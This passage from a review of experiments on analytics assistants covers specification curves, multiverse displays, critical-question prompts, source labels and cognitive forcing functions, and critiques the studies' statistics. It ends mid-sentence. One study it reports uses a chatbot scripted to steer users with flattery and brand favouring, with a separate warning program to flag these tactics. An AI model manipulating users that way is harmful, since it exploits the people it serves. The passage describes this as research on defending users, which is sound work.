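Some of the insights also went beyond the data. As one of the better discoveries, Zheng and colleagues cite the finding that mindfulness practice is a "critical mediator" of low anxiety in women. Filtering a dataset can't establish this causal claim, because less anxious people may find it easier to practise mindfulness. Zheng and colleagues mention this problem in their own review as the "drill-down fallacy", which is mistaking a local difference for a cause.

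*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (2020) describes a related bias that comes from the order in which filters are applied. If the manager filters by furniture first and then sees that returns fell after the policy change, the effect may look specific to furniture even though returns fell for every product. A second branch for the other products would correct that impression, but only if the manager opens it.

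Agents can also follow several branches on their own. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) displays a long-running analysis as a timeline of plans and findings. The user can ask the agent to focus on a finding, explain it further or ignore a column, and can stop or create branches. Twelve students tried it, without a comparison system. During free exploration, 11 went back to earlier findings and examined the underlying data or evidence, and nine started follow-up analyses.

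Starting a follow-up takes more initiative than accepting a report, but it doesn't necessarily test a rival explanation. In one of Liu and colleagues' case studies, a social media analyst wanted to know which columns in a Twitter dataset were related to an unexplained score. He stopped the branch on categories and yes-or-no variables to look at the numerical ones first. The remaining branch identified three numerical variables, and he created a new branch to build a formula from them. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the score, and he asked for the final report without returning to the stopped branch.

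## Experiments: showing several analyses instead of one

Sliders and branches only help users who think of trying something else. An assistant could instead run several defensible analyses and show the results together. Researchers have made such displays for scientific papers for about a decade, but the creators of the best-known tools did little or no testing with users. *Agentic Path Maps* describes an experiment with 48 people who know some statistics but lack the expertise to plan a set of alternative analyses. Participants gave less weight to an extreme result when they saw other results beside it. However, the experiment's design probably exaggerates this benefit, and few participants thought of a specific alternative of their own.

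### How to read a specification curve

The experiment used a specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed for scientific papers. Below the sorted results, the chart has a row for each option, with a mark under every result that used it. Here is a tiny version with four of the invented retailer's figures. (A real curve should contain only analyses of the same quantity, so the manager would first have to say which sales figure and comparison period to use.)

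| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sales | −4.0% | −1.1% | +2.2% | +6.7% |
| Gross sales | ● | | | ● |
| Net sales, returns booked when goods came back | | | ● | |
| Net sales, returns booked to the quarter of sale | | ● | | |
| Compared with the second quarter | ● | ● | ● | |
| Compared with last year | | | | ● |

Each column lists the choices behind one result, and each row shows where the results for one option sit among the others. The three results that use the second quarter for comparison are the lowest, so the comparison period seems to matter. The manager can check this by looking at two columns that differ only in that choice, such as A and D. Columns B and C differ only in the rule for booking returns, and changing that rule turns a rise into a fall.

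Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated the method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They listed five decisions, including which storms to exclude and how to measure the femininity of a name, which produced 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. A negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices, such as ignoring the year and using the logarithm of the damage in an ordinary linear regression.

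A reasonable analysis has to fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another analysis. For example, adding 1 to a number before taking its logarithm is effectively the same analysis as adding 1.1.

The method also includes a test of the whole curve. The researcher shuffles the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and reruns all 1,728 analyses. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when names have no effect, and the researcher compares the real curve with those. The test can show that the results as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance, but not which analysis is right.

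### Interactive displays for researchers

Later tools made these charts interactive. With Boba (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020), an analyst writes the shared code once and marks the places where the options differ. Boba then generates a separate script for every combination of options. It plots each result as a dot and draws the decisions as a diagram, with darker shading for those that change the results more. Clicking a decision splits the dots by option, and selecting a group of dots shows which options produced them.

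In Liu and colleagues' fictional example, a researcher tests whether a simplified page layout helps people with dyslexia read faster. It does in most of her 216 analyses, but some results cluster around zero. She traces these to the choice of device and to statistical models that fit the data badly, and removes the bad fits with a slider. When she moves on to her conclusion, their tool, Boba, locks the earlier views so she can't keep changing the filters and testing again. An analytics assistant could use a similar lock for managers who might otherwise keep changing filters until the results show an increase in sales. Liu and colleagues tried Boba on two published datasets but ran no experiment with users.

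However, a good fit can be misleading. Sarma, Hwang and colleagues (2024) show this in *Milliways* with simulated data about social media use and depression, built so that adjusting for physical activity would distort the relationship between the two. Boba's fit filter kept only the analyses that made this adjustment. The paper's tool, also called Milliways, shows the results beside the options, the code and the raw data, and lets readers exclude options they consider unjustified.

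Five researchers who knew about multiverse analysis tried Milliways on the same simulated data. Four completed all the tasks, and they kept asking whether particular options were justified. The fifth, who had previously thought of such analyses as decision trees, misread the grid of options. Although the other four could see every alternative and noticed that physical activity affected the results, they were more sceptical of leaving it out, when they should have been more sceptical of including it.

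### An experiment with one result or several

*Agentic Path Maps* is named for displays that show the paths an AI agent could have taken but didn't. The agent first finishes the job without interrupting the user. In the paper's example, a teacher asks what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and returns the residents' price. If some don't, the teacher could face a surcharge at the door even after checking every step and finding no mistake.

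The experiment used two scientific datasets for which defensible analyses gave results ranging from negative to positive. One concerned whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and the other whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For each dataset, the researchers had an AI agent, DataVoyager, carry out nine analyses that human experts had specified.

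Participants came mainly from one university and rated their knowledge of statistics at 3 or 4 out of 5. Each person saw a single result for one dataset and several results for the other, in varying order. The procedure for each dataset was as follows:

1. The participant read the question and placed a line on a chart to show the most likely relationship. A slider then widened or narrowed a set of grey lines around it, to show what else the participant thought plausible.
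2. The participant studied the results, which the researchers described as AI-generated, and moved on when ready.
3. With the results no longer visible, the participant recorded a belief again.
4. The participant filled in a questionnaire about mental effort and said what they would do next.

The single-result screen showed one estimate, the choices behind it, a short reason for each choice, and the code. The estimate was always the lowest or highest of the nine. The multiple-result screen was a specification curve that showed half the participants all nine analyses and the other half three (the lowest, the median and the highest). Participants could click on any choice to read the reason for it, or on a decision to read about the trade-offs between its options.

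### Weight of Advice and the main results

The main measure was Weight of Advice, the share of the distance to the displayed value that a person's belief travels:

Weight of Advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (value shown − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 2.0 and ends at 1.4 has a weight of 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

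The table gives the effect of showing several results instead of one. The effects are standardised, so an effect of 1 is a difference of one standard deviation. The last column is the probability, according to the statistical model, that the effect is in the direction the researchers predicted.

| Measure | Effect | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of Advice on an extreme result | −0.63 | −0.99 to −0.24 | 99.9% |
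| Distance of final belief from the median of the nine | −0.38 | −0.76 to 0.00 | 96.5% |
| Width of the range participants found plausible | 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.39 | 73.9% |
| Reading time | 0.96 | 0.68 to 1.25 | 100.0% |
| Load from the difficulty of the task | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 99.4% |
| Load from the presentation | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.67 | 95.2% |
| Productive effort (germane load) | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.50 | 82.4% |

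On the original scale, Weight of Advice fell by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41). For example, someone who would have moved from 0 to 1.4 after seeing 2.0 would move to only about 0.84. Participants spent about 138 seconds longer on the multiple-result screen (103 to 173) and found it harder. The effort they reported putting into learning rose by only 0.18 points on a nine-point scale (−0.15 to 0.51), so there is no good evidence that the extra effort was productive.

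### Problems with the comparison

The biggest problem is that the single result was always an extreme one. The researchers chose extreme results to test whether people anchor on a defensible but unrepresentative result. But anyone who gives the lowest of nine estimates any weight will move towards it, and so end up further from the median. An assistant that picked one of the nine at random would show the lowest or highest only two times in nine. If the single-result screen had shown a typical result, the advantage of showing several would probably have been smaller, and people who saw only the median might even have ended up closer to it than people who saw all nine.

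Weight of Advice was also calculated differently on the two screens. With one result, the researchers measured the change in a person's belief against that result. With several, they measured it against the extreme that the belief had moved towards. Suppose the screen shows −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, and someone who started at 0 fully adopts the middle result. Their weight is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25, although they relied entirely on the AI's analyses. The lower scores therefore suggest that the extremes had less influence, but they don't show that people became more critical of the AI.

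The formula can also give extreme values. If someone starts at 1.9, sees 2.0 and ends at 1.4, the weight is −0.5 / 0.1 = −5. Because the study produced some large outliers, the researchers removed every weight below −0.5 or above 1.5, which departed from their preregistration (the plan they had published in advance). They had a good reason, but they chose the cut-off after seeing the data, which is the kind of analytic choice that multiverse analysis is supposed to expose. The result for distance from the median, which doesn't depend on this ratio, is in the same direction, but its interval reaches zero.

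The median is a questionable standard. Hall, Liu and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* that readers wrongly take the most frequent results in a multiverse to be the most likely ones. Sarma and colleagues think specification curves encourage this mistake by emphasising how often each outcome occurs, which depends on which analyses somebody decided to include. The median of the four retail figures above is a rise of about 0.6%. Adding a near-copy of analysis A that gives −3.9% would change the median to a fall of 1.1%, although the manager would have learned nothing new about sales. *Agentic Path Maps* accepts that a multiverse has no single correct conclusion, but still treats a large move away from the median as misleading.

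Finally, the multiple-result screen also explained the trade-offs between options, and this explanation may have helped people as much as the extra results did. It seems safe to conclude that one extreme result has less influence when people can also see results that contradict it. The experiment gives a much less reliable estimate of how much an ordinary user would benefit.

### Few participants thought of another analysis

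Participants' answers about what to do next are more informative about hypothesis testing than their changes in belief. Only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative: four named a covariate and two named a statistical model. Ten more wanted to change the covariates or the model but didn't say how. The other 32 didn't propose changing either.

Everyone answered this question once after seeing several analyses, so seeing alternatives evidently didn't lead many people to come up with more. This may be partly because the screen had already covered the obvious options. Participants only said what they would try and couldn't run another analysis, so the experiment can't show whether they would have tested a hypothesis. The alternatives were also all different methods for answering the same question, and none was a rival explanation, such as that unhappy couples have fewer children.

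When participants described how they had made sense of several results, they reported quite different strategies:

- Seven became less certain, although the average range of plausible values barely widened.
- Five relied on the median analysis.
- Four looked for the one correct analysis.
- One discounted the analyses.
- One picked the analysis that best matched their existing belief.

Some participants reported more than one strategy, and others may have used strategies they didn't mention. Only one admitted to picking a result that fitted their belief, but the participants were students and acquaintances analysing data about monkeys and strangers' marriages. A sales director whose bonus depends on the answer would have a much stronger reason to do it. Two participants raised the related worry of p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

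Results from the single-result screen weakly suggested the same bias. People put less weight on a result that disagreed with their initial belief than on one that agreed with it, and reported less productive effort. Both intervals include zero, so these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, users of an analytics assistant would resist unwelcome answers whether they were right or wrong.

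About two-thirds of participants preferred the multiple-result screen. One said it let them "critically think myself of why a method was chosen", and another felt they had done more of the work themselves. These comments are encouraging but self-reported, and some participants found the task so confusing that they recorded implausible beliefs.

### A tree of answers to open-ended questions

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to questions with no dataset, such as "Should we fear death?" A language model builds a tree of decisions, and each path through it leads to a different answer. The user might first decide whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else, then choose among further assumptions that follow from that. The user can also start from an answer and trace the decisions behind it, or go back and change one.

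Fifteen students tried the system, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students wrote an essay after talking to ChatGPT and revised it after exploring the tree. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or a conclusion, one reorganised the essay around different readings of the question, and one only added open questions at the end. Another five described how an AI assistant should respond to a controversial request. They first ranked four sample responses and then explored the tree. Two changed their ideal response, and the other three kept theirs but added reasons, conditions or offers of help. Of the five who gathered material for a poem, four said they had learned something about poetry from the tree, and none said so about ChatGPT.

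The revisions are better evidence of critical engagement than a rating would be, because readers can compare the texts. But participants always used the tree second, after they had thought about the question and written something. Another 20 minutes with ChatGPT, or with a blank page, might also have led to changes. With five people per field and no comparison group, the study can't rule this out.

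One participant also found the tree overwhelming, a poet felt "cluttered", and a philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure". The student's worry also applies to business analytics, because a manager who works through a list of accounting options may forget that the original question was why customers return so much furniture.

Of the five who specified an assistant's behaviour, three became more confident in their answer and two became less confident. One of the two explained that greater clarity had made them less sure. That may be the right response to learning how much an answer depends on its assumptions, but a designer who measured success by users' confidence would count it as a failure.

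### How many alternatives to show

*Agentic Path Maps* also compared people who saw three analyses with people who saw nine. With nine, Weight of Advice was slightly lower (effect −0.20, interval −0.74 to 0.34) and beliefs were slightly closer to the median (−0.24, −0.80 to 0.34). Participants found the task somewhat harder (0.22, −0.36 to 0.78) and reported a little less productive effort (−0.14, −0.75 to 0.43). The researchers conclude that extra alternatives bring diminishing returns and that a small sample is a promising compromise. That may be true, but every interval includes zero, and most are wide enough to allow a substantial difference in either direction, so the result doesn't establish that three is better than nine or that the two are equally good.

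The three analyses always included the lowest and highest results, so they covered the same range as all nine, but someone had to run all nine to find those two. If an assistant ran only three of the nine, chosen at random, it would include both extremes in seven of the 84 possible combinations, or one time in 12. Usually it would show a narrower range, which would make the answer look more settled than it is.

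Running many analyses and showing a few avoids this problem, but it takes computing time, which the experiment didn't measure. The dashboard in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) shortens the wait by showing partial results while the remaining analyses run. But a manager in a hurry could anchor on the first result to arrive.

Quantity is only one of eight things that a designer has to decide, according to a framework that the *Agentic Path Maps* researchers drew from 56 papers on displays of alternatives. The eight are:

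- the objective, such as helping users understand the range of answers or choose one of them;
- the structure of the alternatives, for instance whether one choice limits the next (a rule for booking returns matters only if the manager wants net sales);
- who generates and selects them, the user or the agent;
- when they appear, which could be all at once, step by step or on request;
- how many appear;
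- what explanations come with them;
- how to draw them, for example as a list, a tree or a specification curve;
- what users can do with them, such as filtering or asking for more.

The experiment deliberately varied only the number of analyses shown. Participants' suggestions mostly concerned other items on the list. They wanted to filter the analyses, switch a single choice on or off, see the differences highlighted, and start from a simpler overview. A few wanted the AI to say which analysis it preferred. A recommendation would save them effort, but it would also give them a new value to anchor on, so it needs to be tested separately.

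The trees that Ye and colleagues built suggest that the total number of answers may matter less than how much people have to view at once. Their philosophy trees contained 140 answers on average, but users faced one decision at a time and could filter the answers below it. Some users still felt overwhelmed.

An assistant probably shouldn't aim to show a fixed number of analyses for a business question. If nine ways of calculating net sales all show a rise of about 2%, one figure and a note that the others agree would be enough. But if changing the rule for booking returns turns the rise into a fall, the manager should see both figures side by side, with the rule that causes the difference.

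## Experiments: critical questions and labels attached to AI output

Running several analyses takes computing time, and displaying them takes up space and attention. An assistant can instead give one answer and attach a short text, such as a question about its assumptions, a criticism, or a label showing where it came from. For example, "Revenue fell 4% in the third quarter" could appear with the question "Does this figure include returned goods?" Some of these texts have changed what people do, but versions that demand more thought have often worked no better than simpler ones.

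### Forcing functions and explanations phrased as questions

Much of this research builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested three cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, a second slowed the process down, and a third let people choose whether and when to see the recommendation. The forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the recommendation did. But users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024). The designs also mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who like effortful thinking.

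All three designs changed when or whether people saw the recommendation, but none gave them a specific reason to doubt it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had the AI phrase its explanation as a question. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), people who saw these questions judged the logic of an argument more accurately than with ordinary explanations or no feedback.

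For the invented retailer, an ordinary explanation might read, "Lower returns don't prove that customers are happier, because a stricter policy would also reduce returns." The same point as a question would be, "If the company made returns harder, would a fall in returns show that customers are happier?" The manager has to draw the conclusion, but the question already contains the rival explanation. An assistant can generate this question only if it has identified the returns policy as a possible cause. The improvement in accuracy also may not carry over to questions with several defensible answers.

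### Provocations in a spreadsheet

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations with the spreadsheet prototype that Sarkar and colleagues had described the year before. The prototype helps users shortlist, or choose a few rows from a long table. The user types an objective, and the AI suggests factors for ranking the rows. Each factor appears on a card with its criteria and importance, and the user can edit both before applying the factor.

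In the version with provocations, every card also had a yellow box with one or two sentences of criticism. For example, when the AI suggested ranking charities by the size of the grant they had asked for, the criticism was that a larger amount might not mean a greater impact. Another was that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success. The researchers kept the tone factual and didn't present the text as coming from a character. They took the basic technique from education, where Salomon had found that periodically asking students questions about a text led to a lasting improvement in their reading comprehension.

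All but two of the 24 participants had a lot of experience with spreadsheets. Half of the participants saw provocations and half did not. Within each group, six people shortlisted charities for a local grant with the objective "Prioritize children", and six chose films for a "Family movie night of bad movies". All participants thought aloud while they worked and stopped when they were satisfied with their list.

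Drosos and colleagues compared the shortlists within each group to test whether provocations would counteract the tendency of AI users to produce similar work. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median similarity was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them in the charity task, and 0.55 with and 0.77 without in the film task. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each median comes from 15 overlapping pairs of lists made by only six people, so the real sample is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. Provocations also had no significant effect on how often people reflected aloud, what they did in the interface, how reflective they said they had been, or how much they trusted the system.

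The evidence that provocations encourage critical thinking is therefore mainly qualitative. Two researchers analysed what participants said and found signs of several kinds of critical thinking, from understanding a factor to judging it by other criteria. The team acknowledged that it was invested in the idea and said it had dropped many early themes after looking for other interpretations. Thinking aloud may have made the comparison group more reflective than usual, which would hide some of the effect. A larger study might find that provocations make shortlists more varied, but that would still be an odd goal for an analytics assistant, since the interface shouldn't lead two managers who ask about the same quarter's revenue to more different answers.

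The participants' comments also suggested that five conditions influence how people respond to provocations: the urgency of the task, its importance, the user's expertise, whether the user can act on the provocation, and how responsible the user feels for the result. These make sense for the retailer too. A manager with five minutes before a meeting will probably skip a criticism of the revenue definition, but may read it before ordering the winter stock, especially if a shortage would be the manager's fault. An accountant doesn't need a reminder that returns matter. The manager can't do anything with "Revenue has several definitions", but can act on "Net sales rose 2.2%" with a button to switch. MUSE's users likewise tended to act on warnings that came with a practical fix.

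### Questions about assumptions and what-if questions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 214 people online. Participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft based on it. Before giving their final judgment, they had to answer different questions:

- **Assumptions (45 people).** Participants picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. They could select from multiple-choice options or write their own answer.
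- **What-if (50 people).** Participants chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people).** Participants answered the assumption question and then the what-if question.
- **No prompt (60 people).** Participants just clicked "Proceed".

Everyone practised on a short library notice, then worked on an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of meeting minutes to reorganise, and a news summary. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans: a wrong step for the reviews, a missing step for the minutes, and irrelevant steps for the news summary. The errors carried over into the drafts. Participants rated how ready the work was before and after the prompt, then wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers read this feedback to see whether each person had found the planted error or criticised work that contained none.

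Overreliance, which here means missing a planted error, was lowest with assumption questions and highest with what-if questions. The difference between those two groups was significant (p = 0.008, V = 0.19), but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. So assumption questions may have reduced overreliance, what-if questions may have increased it, or both. This comparison therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that assumption questions "reduced" overreliance. Underreliance was also lowest with assumption questions and highest with no prompt, but none of those differences was significant.

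V measures the strength of an association on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = √(χ² / n)

Here χ² is the test statistic, 10.25, and n is the number of observations. A V of 0.19 corresponds to a gap in overreliance of at most about 20 percentage points. It also implies that n was about 285, which is three tasks with errors for each of the 95 people in the two groups. The test therefore treated each person's three answers as independent, although someone who misses one error may be more likely to miss the next. If each person's answers had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the p-value would rise from 0.008 to about 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

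The effort and helpfulness ratings showed a different pattern from the error counts. Participants found assumption questions less mentally demanding than assumption and what-if questions together, but rated the combination as more helpful than either type alone. According to the abstract, users found what-if questions more helpful than assumption questions, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both types of question and a version with no question, six preferred assumption questions, four preferred what-if questions, and one preferred no question.

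The interviews also suggest how the assumption questions could work. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. After reading the question, this person went back to one step of the plan and found that it relied on information missing from the source material. Others returned to material they had overlooked. People often used the what-if question similarly, to check whether the plan made sense, and seldom worked out the consequences of a change. One called it "more mental work than I expected".

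The assumption questions also named specific things that might be wrong, because a language model wrote the multiple-choice options for each step, whereas the what-if questions came from a general template. People may have done better with the assumption questions because they had something concrete to consider, not because looking for assumptions is better than testing hypotheses. The what-if questions required people to imagine the effect of a change. An analytics assistant could run the changed analysis and show the result, so people's poor performance with what-if questions is little evidence about features that let them run such analyses.

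### An accuracy result that points both ways

Ghosh and colleagues also report how often participants judged plans correctly, across plans with and without errors. Participants who answered assumption questions had the highest raw accuracy, followed by those with both types of question, no prompt and what-if questions, in that order. This order reverses completely in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks and accounts for each person giving several answers, with what-if questions ranking highest and assumption questions lowest.

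| | Assumptions | Both | No prompt | What-if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by raw accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Adjusted accuracy, as reported | 33% | 42% | 52% | 58% |
| Adjusted accuracy if the model counted wrong answers | 67% | 58% | 48% | 42% |

Statistical adjustment can change an order, but a complete reversal is suspicious in a randomised experiment. The appendix contains other signs that the model may have counted wrong answers as right. People were less accurate on the tasks with errors in the raw data, but more accurate on them in the model. More open-minded thinkers are also less accurate in the model, which would be surprising. The appendix also contradicts itself about one result. It first says that people who changed their rating of the work tended to be less accurate, and later that they were less likely to be wrong.

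If the coding is reversed, the last row of the table is correct and the evidence for assumption questions gets stronger. The odds of a wrong answer with assumption questions would be 0.45 times the odds with no prompt (95% interval 0.27 to 0.75). If the model is right as published, assumption questions made people less accurate than no prompt. The paper doesn't mention a coding error and describes the adjusted results as consistent with the raw ones.

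The appendix is also unclear about whether this difference is significant. It reports p = 0.002 in one analysis and p = 0.33 in another that corrects for multiple comparisons, but such a correction would not normally change the p-value so much. A reversed code is the most likely explanation for the order, but only the original data could confirm it. Until they do, the experiment is weak evidence that assumption questions are better than a plain answer.

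The tasks also differed from most questions people ask an analytics assistant. The closest was a product-review task in which participants judged a summary of the themes and usability problems in nearly a thousand words of feedback on an app. The paper reports accuracy for that task only as an average over all four groups. Each planted error was also a definite fault rather than a defensible choice. Ghosh and colleagues say that their results may not apply directly to data analysis or spreadsheets.

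### Labels that say who made a suggestion

A label takes less effort to read than a question and doesn't require an answer. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, tested labels on a task close to ordinary business analytics. Their 87 participants, mostly students and graduates of technical subjects, had to prepare material for a boss's report on what drives a company's sales revenue. They chose 5 to 15 of the 33 columns in a dataset about online customers and made at least three charts.

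Participants in all but one group could ask for up to ten suggestions of columns to include. The suggestions came from the same list of seven relevant and three irrelevant columns, shown in random order. Some participants read that the suggestions came from an AI model, others that they came from a well-regarded expert or from a group of analysts in their own organisation, and one group was given no source. The table shows the median for each group.

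| | AI | Expert | Group of analysts | No source | No suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions requested | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Columns selected | 9 | 9 | 7 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Increase in interactions with suggested columns | 31 | 14 | 12.5 | – | – |
| Share of all interactions that involved suggested columns | 36% | 23% | 19% | – | – |
| Reliance, self-reported (1 to 7) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |
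| Regret about relying on suggestions (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | – |

Narechania and colleagues treat interactions as a measure of checking and conclude that people checked suggestions more when they thought the source was AI. The difference between AI and the group of analysts was significant on both measures. But people with the AI label also asked for more suggestions, so they had more suggested columns to interact with. Dividing the share of interactions by the number of suggestions gives about 7% per suggestion for AI, 8% for the expert and 6% for the group. This crude calculation with medians is weak evidence that the label affected how often people asked for help more than how carefully they checked each suggestion. Selecting a column also counted as an interaction, although the person may simply have accepted it.

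The study measured how useful the suggestions were by counting the columns people selected, so someone who accepted all three irrelevant columns would score higher than someone who rejected them. That makes it hard to say whether any label improved the report. The last group is also hard to compare with the others, because that group was told in the instructions that analysts prefer to work without guidance, while everyone else was told that analysts seek it.

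Still, the labels affected how people felt about identical help. Those with the AI label reported the most regret, even though they rated the suggestions' added value higher than people with the expert or group label did. People also waited nearly three minutes before asking the AI for a suggestion, but only 17 seconds before asking the group of analysts. One participant explained that colleagues know the company's habits, such as a director's love of pie charts. Similarly, in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, an experiment on support for treating depression, participants preferred a human source to AI. A label such as "AI-generated" may therefore change the user's attitude without pointing to anything worth checking.

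### Warnings and the wording of advice

Labels can also describe the risk of error. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task how often the AI was wrong, using different wordings. Emphasising the risk of error protected people from the AI's bias better than emphasising its accuracy. "Wrong in 20 of 100 cases" and "right in 80 of 100 cases" contain the same information, so the two wordings must draw attention to different things. An analytics assistant could use such wording only if its error rate were known, and even then a manager could not tell from the rate whether a particular answer was misleading.

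The form of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased AI advice swayed people's decisions when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged something about the case. If this holds in business, "Gross sales fell 4%" would leave a manager freer to decide than "Demand is falling, so order less stock". The sales figure could still mislead the manager if the assistant leaves out returns.

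### When forcing people to think doesn't help

The early success of forcing functions hasn't carried over to every setting. Vejandla and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*) tested three of them with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies using advice from a biased AI. None reduced the influence of the bias, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues report, and the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. Users of an analytics assistant may not enjoy the extra thinking, and a manager who doesn't might answer the prompt as quickly as possible and keep the original view.

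Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in conversations designed to steer people. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at fixed points, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In some groups, a separate program drawn as a dog warned people whenever it detected a tactic. In others, it only briefed them beforehand. Each version was tested with and without a required response, and a control group had no help.

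Without any help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the right moment significantly reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the rate with no help or with warnings alone. The study found no benefit from requiring a reply, but with 30 people per group, it couldn't show that the requirement did harm. Neither briefing made a significant difference.

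The researchers scored only decisions that came right after manipulation, so the study can't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice. An analytics assistant's real mistakes would also be harder to detect than scripted flattery. The simple warnings are still encouraging because a specific, well-timed note takes little of the user's time.

Forcing functions may also work less well when people see them every day. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing functions made people more inclined to accept automated advice, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. The experiments by Ghosh and colleagues and by Drosos and colleagues lasted 60 to 90 minutes, but a sales manager might see the same kind of question 20 times a week, usually beside a good answer.

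Another approach is to leave part of the explanation for the user to work out. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 correct short texts. Each had an AI suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. That fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people caught more errors when the explanation made checking easy. If an assistant can already report that its figure excludes returns, making the manager guess this is probably a waste of effort.

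### Why helpful features can feel unhelpful

In several of these studies, the features people liked most were not the ones that worked best. One reason is that users notice the effort a feature demands but rarely learn which errors it helped them avoid. A manager who answers a question knows that it took 30 seconds, but may never learn that it kept them from ordering too little stock.

People can also mistake ease for understanding. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle with different chatbots. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A chatbot that gave hints produced the largest gains without a matching rise in frustration, so an effective feature doesn't have to be unpleasant. Another, which presented its explanations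 as coming from the user's future self, took more effort but brought people's sense of understanding closest to their actual understanding.

Conversely, a feature can change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the dog experiment, warnings made participants follow fewer manipulative recommendations, but a questionnaire alone would have missed this effect. The warnings didn't make participants significantly more aware of the manipulation or more likely to report it, and four in five never reported any.

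A rating can measure something other than what the designer wants to know. Ghosh and colleagues asked how helpful the questions were for giving feedback to the AI. Two questions may well give people more to write about without helping them find the planted error. In the study by Narechania and colleagues, people who saw the AI label rated the suggestions as valuable but regretted relying on them, so asking only about value or only about regret would have given a one-sided result.

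A company that chooses a feature by user satisfaction could therefore pick one that does nothing, or drop one that works. A better test would include:

- **Sound and misleading answers.** Some of the misleading ones should be correct but incomplete, like the 4% fall in gross sales.
- **A plain answer for comparison.** Ghosh and colleagues found a clear difference between two kinds of question, but not between either one and no question.
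- **The same text without a required reply.** This shows whether forcing adds anything to the information.
- **A record of what people do next.** The company should log requests for net sales or for return rates by product, for example.
- **Several weeks of use.** People may start to click through a question that they read carefully on the first day.

Such a test needs more people than most of the studies above had. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of answers needed in each group is roughly

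n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of misleading answers that people accept without and with the feature. To detect a drop from 50% to 40%, the company would need about 385 answers per group. If each person gives several answers, it needs more than that, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A study with 12 people per group would miss an improvement of this size most of the time.

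Satisfaction still matters because managers who find a question annoying will switch it off or go back to their old dashboard. The company should record how often that happens, along with the errors. If a feature halves the number of misleading answers its users accept, but 80% of people turn it off, the total would fall by only about a tenth.

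## Experiments: asking for the user's view first or withholding the recommendation

Provocations and labels appear with the answer. An assistant could instead ask the manager what they expect before showing any data, or present evidence for and against several explanations without recommending one. Both designs make users form their own hypothesis. In one experiment, people who predicted the pattern in a chart before seeing it drew more correct conclusions, but the facts in question usually matched common sense. Tests of withholding the recommendation have had conflicting results. There are also signs that people cling to views they have worked out for themselves.

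### How exploring data produces false findings

Suppose the retailer's manager checks whether a new returns policy affected any of ten product categories, and in truth it affected none. Return rates vary from week to week anyway, so a category can look different by chance. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

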